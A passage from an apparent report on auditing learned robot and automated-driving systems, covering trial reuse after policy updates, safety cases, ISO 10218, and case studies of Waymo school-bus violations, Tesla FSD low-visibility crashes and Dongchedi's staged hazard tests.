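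Some old trials can count towards the new version. If the vendor feeds the recorded sensor readings from an earlier run to the updated policy, and the policy gives the same commands at every step, the update would not have changed that run. Suppose the auditor has 600 recorded runs from a random sample of parcels, and the new version gives different commands in 40 of them. The auditor can rerun those 40 parcels on the conveyor to complete a set of 600 results for the new version. This works only if the vendor did not train the update on these recordings and any randomness in the policy is the same in both versions.

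Retraining usually changes every command at least slightly. The auditor then has to decide how small a difference is harmless and test that assumption in separate trials. If most commands have changed noticeably, it is simpler to start the count again.

The conservative Bayesian calculation can also use old evidence, through the prior for the updated arm. This saves many trials only if there are strong grounds for believing that the update changed very little, and a vendor's release notes rarely provide them.

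Monitors go out of date when the policy changes. When Huang and colleagues used ActProbe during further training of a policy, they retrained the monitor from scratch after every policy update. When ActProbe was applied to a different policy without retraining, its AUC over the first quarter was between 0.58 and 0.70. Ziegler and colleagues fitted their model separately to each of three robots, and the method that led to the most successful walks on the first robot came second on the other two.

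The warehouse gets no notice when the parcel mix changes, so it has to count parcels to detect a change. If heavy plastic made up 1% of parcels during the audit, a batch of 500 should contain about five. If the share were still 1%, fifteen or more would appear in fewer than one in 4,000 batches, so a count that high would be a good reason to recalculate the failure rate.

### The safety case and the robot rules

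UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that developers use mainly for vehicles, is built around a safety case, in which each claim about risk comes with its evidence. The standard sets no acceptable failure rate or number of trials, so the developer has to argue for both. A safety case for the arm might rest on these claims:

- The arm drops at most 1% of the parcels it handles. The evidence is the fresh trials, run with the rule switched on.
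- Parcels outside the limit do not reach the arm. The evidence is tests of the scale, the labels and the gloss sensor.
- The arm cannot injure a packer. The evidence concerns the fence and the speed limiter, and owes nothing to the drop rate.
- The warehouse will notice when any of this stops being true. The evidence is the parcel counts, the daily scale check and an agreement that the vendor announces every update.

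Setting the argument out like this shows what it depends on. For example, if the gloss sensor fails, the first claim fails too, however many clean trials support it.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance object that safety cases are usually static while conditions change. They add a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, that combines the quality of the data and testing with current readings such as fog, and recalculates confidence in the claim as the car drives. An operator could use it to see when the argument has weakened, but the recalculated confidence is only as accurate as the probabilities in the network.

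For the claim about injuries, the main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, whose new edition came out in February 2025. The first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), is for manufacturers and covers the robot arm as an incomplete machine. The second, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), covers the finished installation, including the gripper, the surrounding machines and how people work around them. Both cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Neither covers robots in places open to the public or the hazards of a robot moving on a mobile base, so they would not be enough for a delivery robot.

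The first part's clause headings cover matters such as mechanical strength, stopping, speed limits, force limits and keeping a distance from people, but none mentions machine learning. These protections are useful with a learned policy because they can act independently of it. A separate speed monitor can stop the arm whatever movement the network requests, and distance monitoring addresses cases like the arm that swung past a packer's head before placing a parcel correctly. If a neural network itself performs one of these functions, for example by recognising people in a camera image, the figure of 45 million above suggests that a few hundred clean trials are far too little evidence.

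Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the new edition also expands the requirements for safety-related control systems and adds cybersecurity, which matters for an arm that receives updates over a network. An annex lists ways to check each design requirement. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* describes the main change as stating outright what careful readers of the 2011 edition had to infer, such as the robot's lifting capability. A lifting requirement concerns the machine's strength, so the warehouse should follow the lower of the manufacturer's rated load and the audit's limit.

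In Europe, a manufacturer that follows a standard can gain a presumption of conformity with the law. The March 2025 European edition of the first part of ISO 10218 has an annex that matches its clauses to the Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC, although Hartmann and colleagues say the new first part has dropped its link to European legislation. The presumption applies once the EU's Official Journal lists the standard, and only to the requirements that the annex covers. The annex does not refer to the Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, which the EU has adopted to replace the directive. A vendor who cites ISO 10218 should therefore state which of the two laws the claim of conformity concerns, and what separate evidence covers any safety function that depends on a learned model.

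## Auditing driving systems already on public roads

Outsiders who want to know how an automated car behaves have much less control over testing than the warehouse, which can rerun trials on the arm in its own building after every update. They rely on footage from cameras that happened to be in the right place, crash reports, or tests of borrowed cars on closed roads. Each source has revealed real failures, but calculating a failure rate usually requires data that only the manufacturer has.

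### Waymo and stopped school buses

Every US state forbids drivers to pass a school bus that has stopped with its stop arm out. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report about a Waymo driverless taxi in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes the car coming out of a side street, crossing in front of a stopped bus near students getting off, and driving away past the stop arm on the other side.

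The Atlanta incident led the school district in Austin, Texas, to search its own video. Its bus drivers had not reported any trouble with Waymo, but cameras on the buses had recorded repeated violations, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that software picks out likely violations, the camera company's staff discard the doubtful ones, and the district's police decide which vehicles get a ticket.

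Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to the company, reports 19 violations between the start of the school year and 20 November, or about 1.5 a week. In one violation, a car drove past a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

Waymo explained the fault in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Software released on 20 August and widely installed in mid-September had changed how the cars predict other road users' behaviour. The software could then wrongly infer that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and the car would drive on to get out of the way. Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. It linked 12 tickets to the fault and said no collisions had resulted.

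FOX 7 Austin lists further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the district's total to 24. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query (an inquiry into whether a recall worked) covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query is still open, and NHTSA has not found that the fix failed. Waymo says it has received no tickets since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

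The operating variable in this case is whether the bus has stopped with its lights flashing and its arm out. At most, the video shows that Waymo's cars repeatedly passed buses in that state, both before and after the November update. That is serious, and establishing it requires no knowledge of the software. Bus cameras are good for establishing this kind of claim because they are present every time the situation arises, and each recording shows the lights, the arm and often the children.

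The video does not give the failure rate per encounter, because the district counts only vehicles that failed to stop. In Austin, 1.5 violations a week would be a failure rate of 0.75% if Waymo's cars met 200 stopped buses a week, and 7.5% if they met 20. According to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's safety chief told reporters that its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". But that figure covers every city, and an "encounter" may include a bus that is driving along.

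Comparisons with human drivers can easily be wrong when the number of encounters is unknown. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* divides 24 violations by the roughly 200 Waymo cars in Austin and gets 12%, against something like 1% for the city's human drivers. But a taxi may drive for most of the day, and so meet many more stopped buses than a private car that is usually parked. If it met twelve times as many, the violation rate per encounter would be about the same for both. Koopman's criticism of Waymo's conduct doesn't depend on this comparison.

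The district's police make the related argument that people seem to learn from tickets and Waymo's cars don't, since about 98% of the drivers who got a ticket did not get a second one. However, if only about 1% of drivers get a ticket in a given half-year, a driver who learned nothing would still have about a 99% chance of avoiding another. A stronger argument is that all the taxis on one software version run the same policy, so 24 tickets to the fleet are evidence about a single driver rather than 24 people who may each have lapsed separately.

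#### Did the fix work?

Because the period after the fix is much longer than the period before it, most incidents could fall after the fix even if it reduced the weekly rate. If there were 20 violations in the nine weeks before the fix and 30 in the thirty school weeks after it, most would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate had fallen from 2.2 to 1. The actual totals are not public. NHTSA marked them as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's notice.

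Austin's own figures are too small to show whether Waymo achieved the "material improvement" it claims. The count rose by five between 20 November and 12 January, which is roughly five school weeks excluding holidays. At the old rate of 1.5 a week, the expected rise was 7.5. Even at that rate, chance would produce a rise of five or fewer about 24% of the time.

The absence of tickets since March, if accurately reported, is better evidence. By the zero-failure formula, about 20 school weeks without a ticket across spring and autumn would put Austin's rate below 0.15 a week, a tenth of what it was. This assumes that the cars still meet as many buses with cameras as before. Waymo could also have avoided tickets by keeping its cars away from bus routes, which would protect the children just as well but would not show whether the policy now stops for buses.

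The cause is also disputed. Koopman objects that many of the videos show cars that never visibly stopped or slowed, which does not fit Waymo's account of cars that yielded and then moved off too soon. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025, and the August software release cannot have caused any that happened before it.

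At least one later violation involved a human mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, examined the 12 January incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). According to its preliminary findings, the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during that stop.

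For a parent or a school district, this is a failure like any other, because the service includes its remote staff. But the source of the error matters when judging the November fix. The fix stopped the cars from putting another vehicle's progress ahead of waiting for the bus, and it could not have prevented a wrong answer from the remote staff in Michigan. Bus video alone would not have revealed the source, since it shows a car stopping and then leaving whether the software or the remote staff made the error.

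An operating limit could have protected students while the engineers worked on the cause. Austin ISD asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., and Waymo declined. Those hours only roughly match when buses are present, but anyone can check whether the cars are driving during them. Koopman argues that Waymo should have excluded stopped school buses from its operational design domain until it could handle them. Waymo took a similar step for a different fault in April 2026. Its cars could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it developed a permanent remedy.

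### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

The investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) began with crashes. FSD is a driver-assistance system, so the driver remains responsible. It relies on cameras and includes a function meant to detect when they have poor visibility and warn the driver.

NHTSA opened its investigation into Tesla FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 it moved the case to an engineering analysis, its highest level of investigation, covering about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the agency's reasons. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect ordinary conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no warning until immediately before impact. In each crash, it had also lost track of a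 vehicle ahead or never detected it.

These reports suggest a failure boundary in visibility, but they do not locate it because "sun glare", "fog" and "dust" are not measurements. Fog has a natural scale in metres, but glare depends on the height of the sun, the direction of travel and the dirt on the lens, and dust may obscure a dark car more than a white one. To place the nine crashes on one axis, an auditor would need the contrast of the camera image or some similar measure.

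The nine crashes also can't show that crashes are more common in poor visibility, because the agency was looking specifically for crashes in those conditions. Comparing crash rates requires the distance driven with FSD switched on in both good and poor visibility. Suppose there had been 100 comparable crashes, nine of them in glare, fog or dust. If those conditions made up 2% of the distance, the crash rate in them would be nearly five times the rate elsewhere. If they made up 10%, it would be slightly lower. The number of vehicles in the investigation, 3.2 million, is not a substitute for this distance, because a car that never uses FSD in fog provides no evidence about how FSD performs there.

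A crash happens only if the system fails and the driver doesn't correct it in time, so crash reports leave out every failure that an attentive driver caught by braking. The system's own failure rate could be far higher than the crash rate. But low sun dazzles people too, and some of the nine drivers might have crashed without FSD. An auditor should ask for records of drivers taking over in poor visibility, with a few seconds of video before each takeover.

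If the agency has described the nine crashes correctly, the warning function, which is a runtime monitor, missed the problem or raised the alarm too late in these cases. We would need the number of times the cameras were impaired to find out how often this happens, and the number of false alarms to judge whether the alarm is usable.

Tesla changed the function after the fatal crash. Jalopnik says that later analysis found the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes. Checking a fix against past crashes is a sensible way to test it without staging new ones, but the update might not have prevented those three, since an earlier warning helps only if the driver has time to act. The sample is also so small that, even if it were a random sample of such crashes, three out of nine would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 7% to 70%.

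The count of nine may be too low. According to Jalopnik, Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying crashes uniformly, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting. Missing crashes would make any rate calculated from the reports too low, but they would not weaken the evidence that the warning function sometimes fails.

In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests, with a reply due by 12 August. 凤凰网's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays an article by the American site Electrek, describes some of them. One is for everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had removed the forward radar from its cheaper models in 2021, and the agency thinks the document may show what the company knew about the weaknesses of relying on cameras alone. NHTSA is also looking at a 2024 change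 that turned the visibility warning from red to yellow and removed its sound, which could have led to more crashes even if the software's perception stayed the same.

An engineering analysis is the last stage before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall. Outsiders can learn little from the file in the meantime. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's public page were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

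A tester with a Tesla, a test track and a fog machine could find part of the boundary without any of these documents. They would drive towards a soft dummy car at a fixed speed, vary the fog between runs, and measure the visibility at which the system stops detecting the dummy or warning the driver. Glare is harder to produce on demand, but they could test it on a straight road facing the low sun for perhaps half an hour each clear evening.

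### Dongchedi's staged hazards

In July 2025, the Chinese car-information platform Dongchedi worked with the state broadcaster CCTV to run large-scale staged tests of driver-assistance systems in dangerous situations, both in town and on a closed stretch of motorway. The motorway tests covered 36 car models and six hazards, including roadworks at night and an animal crossing the road. Tesla's Model 3 and Model X each passed five of the six, and no car passed them all.

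The operating variable here is the type of hazard, a named category. The denominator is known exactly, which is an advantage over the other two cases. Testing 36 models in six situations gives 216 results. But Dongchedi published only one result for each model in each situation, too few to estimate a failure probability with any precision. By the usual 95% bound, a car that passes once could still have a failure probability as high as 95%, and a car that fails once could have one as low as 5%.

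Because no car passed all six trials, the results do show at least one failure for every model tested, provided the trials were fair. That gives buyers good reason not to believe that any car on the Chinese market can be left to drive itself on a motorway.

The ranking of the cars is much less well supported. If all 36 models were equally good, each with a 40% chance of passing any one hazard, an average of one or two would still get five or six passes by luck. Both of the top scorers were Teslas, which is some evidence of a real difference because luck would not favour one maker. The order of the cars in the middle of the table means almost nothing.

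HIMA, the group of car brands that work with Huawei, dismissed the exercise as a "so-called test" and declined to comment further. This response did not address the results, but the use of staged traffic is open to legitimate objections. If a car in front swerves to reveal an obstacle, a swerve that comes half a second later leaves the following car 17 m less to brake at 120 km/h. Two models can therefore face noticeably different tests in what is nominally the same scenario. Differences in the cars' speeds, in the following distances their drivers had selected, or in the software versions installed that week could also explain why one passed and another failed.

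Publishing the measured speeds and distances for every run would resolve much of this. Repeating the runs would resolve the rest, but a tester needs about 39 runs of each model to distinguish one that passes 80% of the time from one that passes 50%. Doing this for every model and hazard would raise the total from 216 runs to more than 8,400. A more practical plan is to repeat the disputed results and use the remaining runs to vary one hazard. If a car hits the stopped vehicle at 120 km/h, the tester can try 100 and 80 km/h. A pass at 100 km/h would be more useful to the driver than a second failure at 120 km/h, which would mostly confirm the first. The tester should also keep some hazards unpublished for next year's round.

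### What regulators can obtain

In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles without government approval before sale, and NHTSA steps in when it sees signs of a defect. One of its main sources is the reports that companies must file, under a standing order from 2021, about certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. When a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, the company told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA.

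A duty to report crashes doesn't cover dangerous manoeuvres that end without one. The Austin violations involved no collisions, which is why the case began with a news video and a school district's cameras. When NHTSA requested video in its letter to Waymo, it treated incidents outside the reporting order as a separate category. If companies also had to report serious traffic violations, NHTSA would have learned of this failure earlier, at least for violations that Waymo itself had noticed. Waymo says it found the first one through internal monitoring on 22 September, nearly a month before the investigation opened.

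Once an investigation is open, the agency can require the company to supply information. In the same letter, it asks Waymo how many times each vehicle has encountered a stopped school bus, a number missing from the public record. It also asks for the software version in each incident, video from at least 30 seconds before the violation, any involvement of remote staff, and the results of Waymo's own tests. A company that fails to answer can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

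| Missing from the public evidence | Record that would supply it | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| How many stopped buses Waymo's cars met | Fleet logs, or complete bus video | NHTSA, which has asked for the count, or the school district |
| Whether software or remote staff caused each later violation | Messages between car and assistant | NHTSA and the NTSB |
| How far Teslas drove with FSD on in glare, fog and dust | Trip logs with a measure of image quality | Tesla, or NHTSA on demand |
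| How often Tesla drivers prevented a crash | Takeovers, with video | Tesla, or NHTSA on demand |
| Whether a Chinese model would fail the same hazard again | Repeated track trials with measured speeds and distances | Any tester with a track |

Regulators in most other large markets inspect more before a car reaches the road. The draft UN regulation on automated driving combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety case with tests of the vehicle on tracks and public roads.

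An audit of this kind could have examined how Waymo checked its August software before release, and why the validation of the November fix did not catch the violations that followed. A track test could have the car approach a school bus forty times, from both directions, with the bus's stop arm out and the remote assistants on duty. But the inspector has to think of including the bus, and one working from a European list of road hazards might not, because stop arms are used mainly in North America.

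The UN's 90% pass mark for driver-assistance systems would suit some of Dongchedi's hazards, and it would at least require repeated runs. It would be less useful in the Tesla case unless the tests included low sun or thick fog.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government require safety information from companies, makes it a crime to withhold or misstate that information, and provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. The government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. In February 2025, China's authorities told carmakers to register software updates and report safety incidents involving driver assistance. In September 2025, they proposed a mandatory standard for driver-assistance systems that includes track and road tests. If regulators receive every update and the incidents before and after it, they can compare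 the old version with the new one, which Austin could not do.

Regulators can see evidence that the public cannot. NHTSA's total for the school-bus incidents is confidential, and so is most of the Tesla file. Approval in Europe does not necessarily make the evidence public either. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that the Dutch file on Tesla's system is sealed, and that Tesla redacted its explanations of two fatal US crashes in which its cars had stopped in live traffic lanes. Companies have some legitimate secrets to protect, but they have little reason to withhold the number of stopped school buses their fleets have encountered.

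Austin could produce that number itself. If its camera company kept the video from a random sample of bus stops, including those with no violation, a reviewer could count the vehicles that approached the bus and those that failed to wait. This would give failure rates for Waymo and for human drivers on the same streets, under the same definition of failure.
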